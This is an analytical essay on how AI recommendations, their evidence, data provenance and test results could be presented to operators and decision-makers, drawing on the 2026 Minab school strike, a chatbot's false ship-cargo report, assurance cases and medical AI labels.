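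Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld later argued that explanations help when they let a person verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because checking that it crosses no walls is much easier than solving the maze. A list of the words that led an AI to call a review positive is less useful, since the reader still has to read the review and judge it. On this view, Bansal's participants gained little because the explanations did not make the AI's answers much easier to check.

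Kornowicz cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat over-reliance as partly a decision about whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. If people decide it isn't, they accept the advice. An operator with about two seconds for each track will not read three sentences about it, but she might glance at a small graph of its altitude over the last minute. On the *Vincennes*, such a graph would have made it very easy to check the claim that the aircraft was descending.

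Checking a reason is easier than checking the conclusion. The graph can show that an aircraft is descending, but airliners also descend to land. There may be nothing on the screen that proves a track is hostile in the way that a line through a maze proves there is a way out. Fok and Weld's argument therefore supports linking each stated reason to the raw data behind it. It gives less reason to hope that an explanation can establish what the aircraft is.

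### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), argues that the recommendation itself is a problem, because an operator whose display suggests "hostile" tends to consider only whether to accept that answer. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the software may rule out unlikely possibilities but need not choose among the rest. The operator picks a hypothesis, such as "airliner" or "fighter", and the software shows her the evidence for and against it.

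Le and colleagues, who include Miller, built such a tool using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence x, it is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

Positive weights support the hypothesis and negative weights count against it. Logarithms let the user add weights instead of multiplying ratios. For the hypothesis that a track is hostile, with invented rates and logarithms to base 10, the display might show:

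| Evidence | Share of hostile tracks | Share of harmless tracks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transponder reply | 90% | 3% | +1.48 |
| Descending | 60% | 15% | +0.60 |
| Inside a civil airway | 20% | 80% | −0.60 |

The total is +1.48, a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of "hostile". If 2% of tracks are hostile, the probability that this one is hostile is only 38%, because the weights leave out how rare hostile aircraft are. An operator who compared only the evidence on each side would probably get this wrong, so the display should also show the starting odds.

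Listing the evidence as separate items helps when the operator has information that the program lacks. If she has heard over the radio that an airliner's transponder has failed, she can ignore the first line. The other two lines cancel out, so the probability falls back to 2%. With a single label, she would have to guess how much the missing reply had contributed. Le and colleagues allow for this by letting a person raise or lower the importance of each feature, down to zero.

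Adding the weights also assumes, as the study's classifier does, that the features are independent once the truth is known. An electrical fault may cause an airliner both to lose its transponder and to descend, and adding the weights would then count the fault twice.

Le and colleagues tested the approach with online participants who judged from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three price levels but no prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions and followed the AI's errors less often than the group that saw the prediction, but it also missed slightly more of the AI's correct answers. According to Kornowicz, the extra evidence did not slow people down.

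Kornowicz's own test was less favourable. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. He paid them up to £6 extra for accuracy and measured it with the Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The AI alone scored 0.178.

| Help given | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per case |
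|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group, which represented evaluative AI, had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. People took longer when they had evidence, and that difference was statistically significant. Only 63% of the last group opened the evidence on both sides for all four strangers. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 characteristics, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking, even without a recommendation to follow, although a short written answer is a weak guide to how somebody thought.

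Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence by default, while Kornowicz's participants had to click for it. Kornowicz also compared evaluative AI with no AI help, whereas Le and colleagues compared it only with other kinds of AI help. His AI was not much better than his participants, 44% of whom beat it unaided, so it could not help them much. Each participant had only four cases, so his experiment could also easily have missed a small benefit.

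Neither experiment involved trained people doing their own job, which is where Miller expects the approach to be most useful. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a version that shows evidence for and against different diagnoses of skin cancer, but when Kornowicz wrote in November 2024, nobody had tested it with users. An air defence trial would also need a realistic time limit, because Kornowicz's participants took about ten seconds longer per case when they could request evidence than when they had no help. An officer with ninety seconds could spend an extra ten on one doubtful track but would not have time to do this for forty tracks.

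## Showing where the information came from and how old it is

An operator who can trace a stated reason back to the raw data can check the reason, but the data may be wrong or out of date. To judge that, she needs the data's provenance, the record of where and when the information originated and what people or software did to it afterwards. The US military had two serious failures of provenance in 2026. A building was still labelled as military after it had become a school, and a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report.

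### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In early April, Minab's general prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including 120 students and 26 teachers (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). UN and Iranian officials had earlier given a figure of at least 168 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

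Public evidence establishes that the building was a school. It stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target.

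Almost everything known about events inside the Pentagon comes from unnamed officials, who described an internal investigation to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had not released its report by mid-October, when *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

According to these officials, American records had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the database used for targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind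 schedule.

The site then went into the Maven Smart System with its old label and was among the targets recommended for the first day. It is unclear whether software or staff made that recommendation. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude model, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one, but the reports do not show that the school was among them. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. Public reporting does not show that AI nominated the school, although Maven may have helped to rank it.

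### Why nobody caught the error

One explanation for the strike on the Iranian school is that people had kept poor records. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign gave this account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the base would have been on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database, though even Iranian business listings included the school.

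Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared old and new images or searched the internet. But software only runs such checks if somebody sets them up or asks for them, and it's unclear whether anyone asked for an image comparison. AI's record in targeting also gives little reason for confidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of AI's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

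Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation put more weight on speed and on reliance on AI. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Some Centcom personnel also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

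The hurry began with political events rather than the software, though. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, and the collapse of negotiations left only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express. Without Maven, the planners might have attacked fewer sites or approved the same number with even less scrutiny.

A third explanation is that the Pentagon had removed a check by cutting Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration ended the wider harm-reduction programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Whether the team would have questioned this target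 is unclear.

It is also unclear whether Centcom used "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this check on the first day of a campaign. The site did go through other human reviews, and officials said confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout.

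These explanations are compatible. The error began with the wrong label, since planners would have removed the site from the list if the database had listed it as a school. Speed and the missing review help explain why the label was not corrected. The poor records don't rule out a fault in Maven either. It combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders, so it was a natural place to warn them that the label was old.

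"Outdated imagery" is also only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls had been up for about two years, and the school had a visible soccer pitch. Even the old imagery could have raised doubts in someone who didn't already believe the building was part of a base.

### The changes to Maven

By September, Centcom, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office had made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source information, which might include a business listing for a school. It has also strengthened how it reviews and updates planned targets before a strike. A person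 familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database by itself. If it flags a school and the planners drop that target, the wrong label stays in the database for the next planner or another program to read until a person changes it.

The new checks could also reinforce officers' expectation that Maven will detect out-of-date information. The breast-screening readers described earlier found fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, and a targeting officer may look less closely at a site that Maven has not flagged. The display should at least distinguish "checked against current imagery, no conflict found" from "not checked", because otherwise the officer would see no warning in either case.

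### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes an intelligence report from that spring, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

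The account comes from unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. According to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with open-source information and reached the wrong conclusion. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says instead that the analyst supplied this mixture. The difference matters because an analyst who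 had chosen the sources could at least tell a reader what they were.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This second step probably did more to keep readers from noticing the error, because the standard format made the claim look like the work of an analyst who had examined the sources. Someone who reads the same claim in a chat window knows what produced it and may think to check it. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they investigated, so the report either had no label showing that AI was used or had one that nobody noticed.

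According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it isn't known what checks the report went through before it circulated, or whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*.

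### What a better record would have shown

The military label had once been accurate, whereas the claim about the cargo was apparently false from the start. A single remedy is therefore unlikely to catch both kinds of error. Suppose every claim that reached a decision-maker came with four extra pieces of information. On the press accounts, the two records might have looked like this:

| | Minab site | Chinese ship |
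|---|---|---|
| Claim | Revolutionary Guard facility | Carrying nuclear weapons components |
| Latest observation used | About 2019 | Probably spring 2026 |
| Unresolved objections | Analyst's note, 2019 | None known |
| Who or what drew the conclusion | Human analysts | A chatbot |
| Independent origins of the claim | Possibly one | One, the chatbot's answer |

Every input should show the date of the observation it is based on. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times, so a "last reviewed" field could have put a reassuringly recent date beside a very old label. Combining sources creates a similar problem, because a new drone image of the naval base does not update the label on the school. The display should show the age of the oldest input the recommendation depends on.

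Even a low rate of change adds up over the years. If 1% of military sites pass into civilian use each year, the chance that a given site has done so after n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a military site had a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be military, the chance that it had done so would be about 7% after seven years and 14% after 15. A list of 1,000 sites that nobody had observed for seven years would include about 68 that were no longer military. The 1% figure is invented, but a defence ministry could estimate the real rate by rechecking a random sample of its own database.

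Rechecking old information takes time. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old. If most entries are that old, a warning about age will appear on nearly every target and staff will learn to ignore it. Setting different age limits for different kinds of site would help, since a runway is less likely to change its use than an office building. Even then, Centcom might have had to choose between rechecking the old entries before the attack on Iran and hitting 1,000 targets on the first day.

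Showing the date would not have stopped the false report about the ship, because the report was new. A recent date might even have made it more convincing.

The analyst's note could have saved the school only if it had appeared beside the target. Software could match locations so that any note about a place appears on the record of every target near it. An objection should stay on the record until a named person resolves it and writes down why, so that a planner in a hurry can't just close it.

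If 50 of 1,000 proposed targets had an unresolved note and each note took an analyst two hours to settle, ten analysts could settle them all in ten hours. That seems a small amount of work even in the last days before a war, although the number of notes could be much higher. The school stood less than 100 yards from the naval base, so a search by location would also have brought up notes that concerned only the base. Some objections will be stored in systems more secret than the target database. For these, the display could show only that an objection exists and whom to ask.

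As far as is known, no one objected to the report about the ship before it went out, so this measure would have had nothing to display. A rule requiring the analyst to state the most plausible innocent cargo might have produced an objection, provided the analyst did not ask the same chatbot to write it.

**A mark on machine-written text.** The ship report needed a mark identifying its machine-written text that would survive the second use of AI. A line at the top of the page can disappear when somebody asks a chatbot to rewrite the document, and copying text often leaves hidden file data behind. Some AI companies add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that software can detect, but paraphrasing weakens it.

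Keeping the mark outside the text would be safer. The reporting system could hold a separate record for each claim, such as "cargo identified by chatbot from manifest, not yet checked by a person". An AI tool could then change the wording of the claim but not the record. This requires the chatbot to be connected to the reporting system. If an analyst pastes in text from a commercial chatbot, the system will record the analyst as the source, and the unit has to rely on the analyst to declare where the text came from.

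Marks would also lose their value if they were everywhere. More than 1.3 million personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in five months, according to TechRadar. If the same mark appears on a memo whose grammar a chatbot corrected and on a cargo identification that a chatbot invented, readers will soon stop noticing it. The record should therefore distinguish text that AI edited from conclusions that it drew.

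Marking AI-generated labels would not have helped in the Minab case, because people had made the wrong label. It might have done harm if reviewers had taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the label was correct.

**Counting independent origins.** A claim that reaches a decision-maker by several routes may come from a single observation. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, or circular corroboration when people treat the repeats as confirmation. It is a form of the double counting described earlier, but it can happen between organisations that do not know they are repeating each other.

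Suppose a ship of this kind has a 1% chance of carrying weapons components, and a report that it is carrying them is 20 times as likely if it is as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to 17%. If two other units repeat the report in their own summaries and an officer counts all three as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by 20 three times and gets 99%. A chatbot that searches the files later could find all three documents and make the same mistake.

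To prevent this, software could trace each claim back to the observation or inference it came from, and count only the separate origins. At Minab, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders may all have accepted the site's classification, but if they all relied on the same database entry, the count would have been one. For the ship, the software would have to count the origins of the conclusion rather than of the inputs. The manifest, the signals intelligence and the open-source information could look like three sources in agreement, but the conclusion that together they meant nuclear components seems to have come only from the chatbot.

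Of the four measures, only this one might have raised doubts in both cases, but it could also be the most expensive. Agencies often hide a source's identity to protect it, so they would need to give each source a code that lets software recognise a repeat without revealing who or what the source is. Much true intelligence has only one origin, so a strict rule requiring two for every claim would sometimes let a real shipment through. A single origin should instead prompt a closer look before anyone acts. In the ship case, officials took that closer look only after the aircraft had taken off, and it would have been cheaper to do so earlier.

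Two reports with independent origins can both be wrong. A second analyst with a new image of Minab might have seen the base next door and classified the school as part of it.

### Existing standards for sourcing

Intelligence services have long had rules about sources. NATO forces grade a report with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. The best number requires confirmation from other independent sources, so counting origins is not a new idea. The grade contains no date, so a label that deserved a high grade when an analyst wrote it keeps that grade ten years later unless somebody revises it. A chatbot would be hard to grade except with an F, which means that nobody can judge the source's reliability.

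The 2015 versions of US Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 set standards for finished analysis. Analysts are to cite their sources and describe the sources' quality, including how current the information is. They must also separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and consider alternatives. An analyst who followed these rules would have said that the nuclear cargo was an inference and shown what it was based on.

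The rules apply less well to Minab, because they govern what analysts write for readers, and the failure there was in a database entry that passed into planning software. They also do not settle how to check a chatbot's work. Officials told CNN that AI tools and safety standards vary across the government, with no single standard for verifying the results.

Both the NATO grades and the American directives rely on the writer knowing where each claim came from. A language model can write a fluent but false account of its sources, as it can any other part of a report. Each reference should therefore be a working link to the original record, and the reporting software could reject any report with links that don't work. That would catch invented sources, but not a real source that fails to support the claim. A link from the false report to the ship's manifest would have worked, and somebody would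 still have had to read the manifest to check the claim.

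## Showing assurance evidence beside the recommendation

A link to a ship's manifest lets an officer check one claim about one ship, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot that read the manifest makes mistakes. For that she needs assurance evidence, which comes mostly from tests on many cases. Because she is deciding a single case, even good test results can mislead her if nobody relates them to what is on her screen.

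### From a thousand test images to one

Suppose a program examines drone images and labels each vehicle as a missile launcher or a lorry. Engineers test it on 1,000 images, half of launchers and half of lorries:

| Images | Correct labels | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 882 of 900 | 98% | 97% to 99% |
| Hazy | 58 of 100 | 58% | 48% to 67% |
| All | 940 of 1,000 | 94% | 92% to 95% |

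The manufacturer can truthfully advertise the program as 94% accurate. An officer who remembers that figure while looking at a hazy image will expect about one label in 17 to be wrong. In haze, more than two in five labels are wrong, so the program does only slightly better than guessing.

The narrow interval for all the images measures only how precisely the engineers know the average accuracy. The accuracies for clear and hazy images both fall outside it. The hazy figure is the one that applies to a hazy image, even though it is less precise and the lower end of its interval is below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The average also depends on the weather during the test. In a theatre where half the images are hazy, the same program would be right only 78% of the time.

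The officer needs to know how much the label should change her mind. If the program is right equally often on launchers and lorries, a "launcher" label has a likelihood ratio of 98/2, or 49, on a clear image and 58/42, or about 1.4, on a hazy one. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the label raises the probability that this vehicle is a launcher from 10% to 84% on a clear image, but only to 13% on a hazy one.

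Conditions other than haze may also matter. Suppose 12 of the 100 hazy images were taken at dusk, and the program was right on five of them, or 42%. That figure is more relevant to a hazy image at dusk than 58% is, but its interval, from 19% to 68%, is too wide to help the officer much. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every image belongs to many groups, each with its own accuracy. The narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer tests, and the narrowest, which contains only the image on the screen, has none.

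Statisticians often blend the narrow figure with the broader one. They might count the 58% as if it came from 20 extra dusk images, of which the program got 11.6 right. Adding the real results gives 16.6 out of 32, or 52%. The choice of 20 is partly a judgement, though engineers can base it on how much accuracy varies between other groups of images.

Engineers should choose the groups before they see the results, because if they examine enough groups, some will look bad by chance. They should also choose conditions that someone can recognise during use. Camouflage might affect accuracy more than haze does, but an operator looking at a well-camouflaged launcher doesn't know it is there.

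### What an assurance case contains

Test results are only part of the reason to trust a system. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers developed the form for hazardous industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. For the image program, they might build one as follows:

1. State the claim. "Version 4 is accurate enough to suggest vehicle types to analysts, using daylight images from this drone's camera."
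2. Set out the argument, by dividing the claim into smaller ones that together would make it true. The program is accurate in all the weather the unit expects. The test images resemble the ones the unit will collect. Analysts notice most of the program's errors. The unit runs the same version that the engineers tested.
3. Attach evidence to each smaller claim, such as results for each kind of weather, a comparison of the test images with recent ones from the area, and a trial with analysts.
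4. List the open doubts and name the person who must resolve each one. Perhaps all the clear images came from one desert, or nobody has tried the program on camouflaged launchers.

The result on hazy images contradicts the claim that the program is accurate in all expected weather. The engineers must either improve the program or narrow the main claim to clear images. If they narrow it, a run-time monitor has to detect haze during use.

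Setting out the argument lets a reviewer challenge one step without disputing the data. She might accept that analysts caught most errors in a trial but object that they knew to look for them. Test reports alone would make that weakness much harder to see.

An assurance case can also become paperwork for defending a decision somebody has already made. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. The list of open doubts is therefore worth reading first, and a very short list is a reason for suspicion.

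An officer with ninety seconds to decide can't use the full assurance document. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 375 words if she did nothing else. The document is also arranged by claim, so the facts about haze may be spread over several chapters. It is useful earlier, when a commander decides whether a unit may use the program and under what restrictions. For the officer, somebody has to work out in advance which few facts matter for each kind of image, and engineers have to build a display that shows those facts when such an image appears.

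### What senior officials asked for

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British study, offers some evidence of what decision-makers want to know. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it from CETaS, the security research centre of the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers gathered views from 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security, in which 16 senior officials discussed intelligence assessments that included outputs from an imaginary but plausible classifier.

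The officials examined the AI's output much more closely than they would normally examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable relying on a model nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources that people could interpret. They were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out what had caused them. They thought its output could justify starting an investigation, but was not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

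A minority of the officials asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained the model and how it had performed in earlier use. They then led the discussion, which left some of the others out. One person who knew little about AI said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." So adding technical detail to a briefing may change who influences the decision, as well as how much everyone knows.

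The demand for corroboration is sensible because test results can't show whether this particular vehicle is a launcher, while an independent source can provide evidence about it. Suppose the unit intercepts a radio message that is ten times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher. If one vehicle in ten is a launcher, the message alone raises the probability to 53%. Adding a "launcher" label on a clear image raises it to 98%, but the same label on a hazy image raises it only to 61%. An officer who describes the label on a hazy image as "corroborated by signals intelligence" is therefore relying mostly on the message.

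Corroboration takes time, though, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time AI saves. The second source must also have a different origin from the first.

The study is better evidence of what officials say they want than of what helps them. The exercise had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, which may have made them more cautious. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out tactical decisions, so the findings may not apply to an officer at an air defence battery. Unlike a minister, who can ask for a second source and wait for it, the officer may have to act without one.

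### Reducing the evidence to one rating

Hughes and colleagues propose condensing the technical evidence in stages before it reaches the decision-maker. The analyst starts with several measures, such as error rates, the origin of the training data, and precision and recall at different thresholds. (Precision is the share of "launcher" labels that are right, and recall is the share of launchers that the program finds.) The analyst reduces these to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, which presumably means how steady its performance has been, and then combines the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps determine which phrase from the Probability Yardstick the final assessment uses and what the assessment says about the analyst's confidence.

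There are good reasons for simplifying. Ministers have little time, and the analyst is responsible for understanding the model's limits. One interviewee thought that a report had gone wrong if readers needed any skill to interpret it. Another warned that a detailed account of an AI tool could lead decision-makers to give it too much weight.

But the reduction can hide differences that should change a decision. Suppose two programs are each right on 940 of 1,000 test images, half of them of launchers, and have scored 94% in every test for three years:

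| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers labelled "launcher" | 440 of 500 | 500 of 500 |
| Lorries labelled "launcher" | 0 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Chance that a "launcher" label is right if one vehicle in ten is a launcher | 100% | 48% |

The programs are equally accurate and consistent, so they would get the same rating. But an officer deciding whether to strike a vehicle should much prefer A, while a convoy commander who wants to avoid every launcher should prefer B, because A misses 12% of launchers.

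A single rating can also hide the effect of the weather. A program that is right on 98% of clear images and 58% of hazy ones will do well in dry months and badly in hazy months. Because its record looks inconsistent, an analyst might rate it "moderate", which is too low for a clear image and too high for a hazy one. An officer could predict much of the variation in its accuracy by looking at the sky.

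The display can also leave out the sample size. A program that was right on 47 of 50 images is 94% accurate too, but its confidence interval runs from 84% to 98%.

Analysts could avoid much of this by calculating the measures for the present conditions, and for the kind of error that matters to the decision, before combining them. The rating would then describe the judgement the decision-maker faces rather than the model in general. This would take more work, and many conditions would have too few tests to support any rating.

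The scheme also keeps technical information available, perhaps in an annex, for decision-makers who ask for it. This suits an official with a technical background and time to prepare, but it is less suitable for a fact that could reverse the decision. People often don't open optional material, even when they are paid for accuracy, as Kornowicz's participants were. The poor result in haze should therefore be in the main text whenever the image is hazy.

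Hughes and colleagues also recommend short, optional briefings by experts just before high-stakes meetings. The officials in the exercise considered a technical expert in the room essential. Unlike an annex, a briefing lets people ask questions, and it takes place while they can still absorb the explanation. An air defence unit could hold a similar briefing at the start of each shift, when the crew already knows the weather.

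### What British guidance followed

The study recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that sets standards for British intelligence analysts, write guidance on uncertainty in AI-assisted intelligence. The guidance would include standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for mentioning AI to decision-makers. Participants generally thought most finished assessments would need to state only that analysts had used AI.

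The government made no firm commitment. In the UK government's *Alan Turing Institute*, a news story published with the study in April 2024, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published eleven months later, describes how analysts communicate probability and confidence but does not mention AI. The intelligence agencies may have internal guidance on AI, but none seems to be public.

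The 2025 guidance would still help with AI outputs. Under it, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain in writing where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the hazy image, an analyst could restore most of the information lost in the single rating by writing: "Confidence is low because the identification relies on software that was right on 58 of 100 hazy test images. A clear image would raise confidence."

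### Labels on medical software

American medicine has gone further in attaching standard information to AI tools. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) designed a label called "Model Facts" and first used it for Sepsis Watch, a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Such labels are often compared to nutrition labels on food. ONC, the federal office that certifies health-record software, cited the label several times in its 2024 HTI-1 rule, according to DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

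From January 1, 2025, the rule required suppliers of certified health record software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for the AI products they distributed, including each tool's output, its intended and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to get a plain-language description, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says suppliers may show it directly, put it behind a further click, or link to it. A supplier could therefore comply without putting any of this information beside the recommendation.

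The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, produced its own label, or "model card", to meet the rule. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template Only* (2024) has spaces for the intended patients, settings that call for caution, and known risks and biases. CHAI (2024) says the card is mainly for transparency, and suggests that hospitals could use it when deciding what to buy.

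A buyer needs to know whether the model suits the hospital's patients in general, while a doctor at the bedside needs to know whether it is reliable for a particular patient. The model's card is the same for every patient, so a doctor who has read it once has little reason to open it again.

Some lines on a card matter every time the software is used. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* describes the card for Aidoc's software that looks for bleeding in the brain. The software sends clinicians a compressed preview of the scan, and the card warns them to use the preview only to decide which scans to look at first, not for diagnosis. The people who bought the software might be the only ones who read the card, whereas a warning on the preview itself would reach the person about to misuse it.

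### Do clinicians read the labels?

In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the requirement, arguing that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes. The California Department of Justice (2026), in a letter opposing the change, quotes ONC as saying there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified one.

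California replied that health care providers had told its investigators they needed clear information from suppliers. Many hospitals said they knew little about how suppliers had built their models, and relied on the suppliers' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. The letter also cites a survey of CHAI's members, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. But CHAI promotes such labels, and people can consider a label important without ever opening it.

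ONC's argument also has a weakness, because a lack of public evidence doesn't show that nobody reads the labels. Software suppliers can record how often people use a function, and ONC (2025) reports in the same proposal that customers of Epic, a large supplier, had used one function to reconcile 66 million medications between records. A count of how often clinicians opened a label would be much better evidence than either side's general claims.

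The labels could still be useful even if the count at the bedside were zero. A purchasing committee might read a label once and reject a bad product, which would protect thousands of patients whose doctors never saw the label. But a count of zero would be a strong reason not to treat the label as a safeguard at the moment of decision.

ONC's final rule, published on October 28, 2026, removes all the source-attribute requirements effective December 28, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it did not scale back its proposal on the labels. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep them, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports.

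Suppliers can still provide labels voluntarily. They may also have duties under customer contracts, anti-discrimination law and, for some products, Food and Drug Administration rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. A hospital that wants the information will increasingly have to negotiate for it. A defence ministry is often a large enough customer to insist on test results in the contract, and should probably do so before committing to a supplier.

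### A panel for one decision

For the hazy image, a display could put the most relevant parts of the assurance case on one screen. Every detail in this example is invented:

| Line | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Suggested label: launcher |
| Tested accuracy in like conditions | Haze: right on 58 of 100 images (likely range 48% to 67%). Said "launcher" for 29 of 50 launchers and 21 of 50 lorries. Version 4, tested March 2026 |
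| Known failures | Mistakes fuel tankers for launchers in haze |
| What would change the answer | A clear image from a lower pass, especially one showing a tanker's filling hatches |

The recommendation is labelled "suggested" because no person has confirmed it. Without that word, a red "LAUNCHER" label would look the same whether it came from the program or from an analyst who had examined the vehicle.

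The accuracy line replaces the advertised 94% with the program's accuracy on images like this one. The counts show that the 58% figure comes from only 100 images, and the range shows that the true figure could be 50%, so that the officer doesn't read too much into the estimate. The date and version matter because a software update can make an old result irrelevant. If the program has changed since the test, or nobody has tested it in these conditions, the line should read "no comparable tests".

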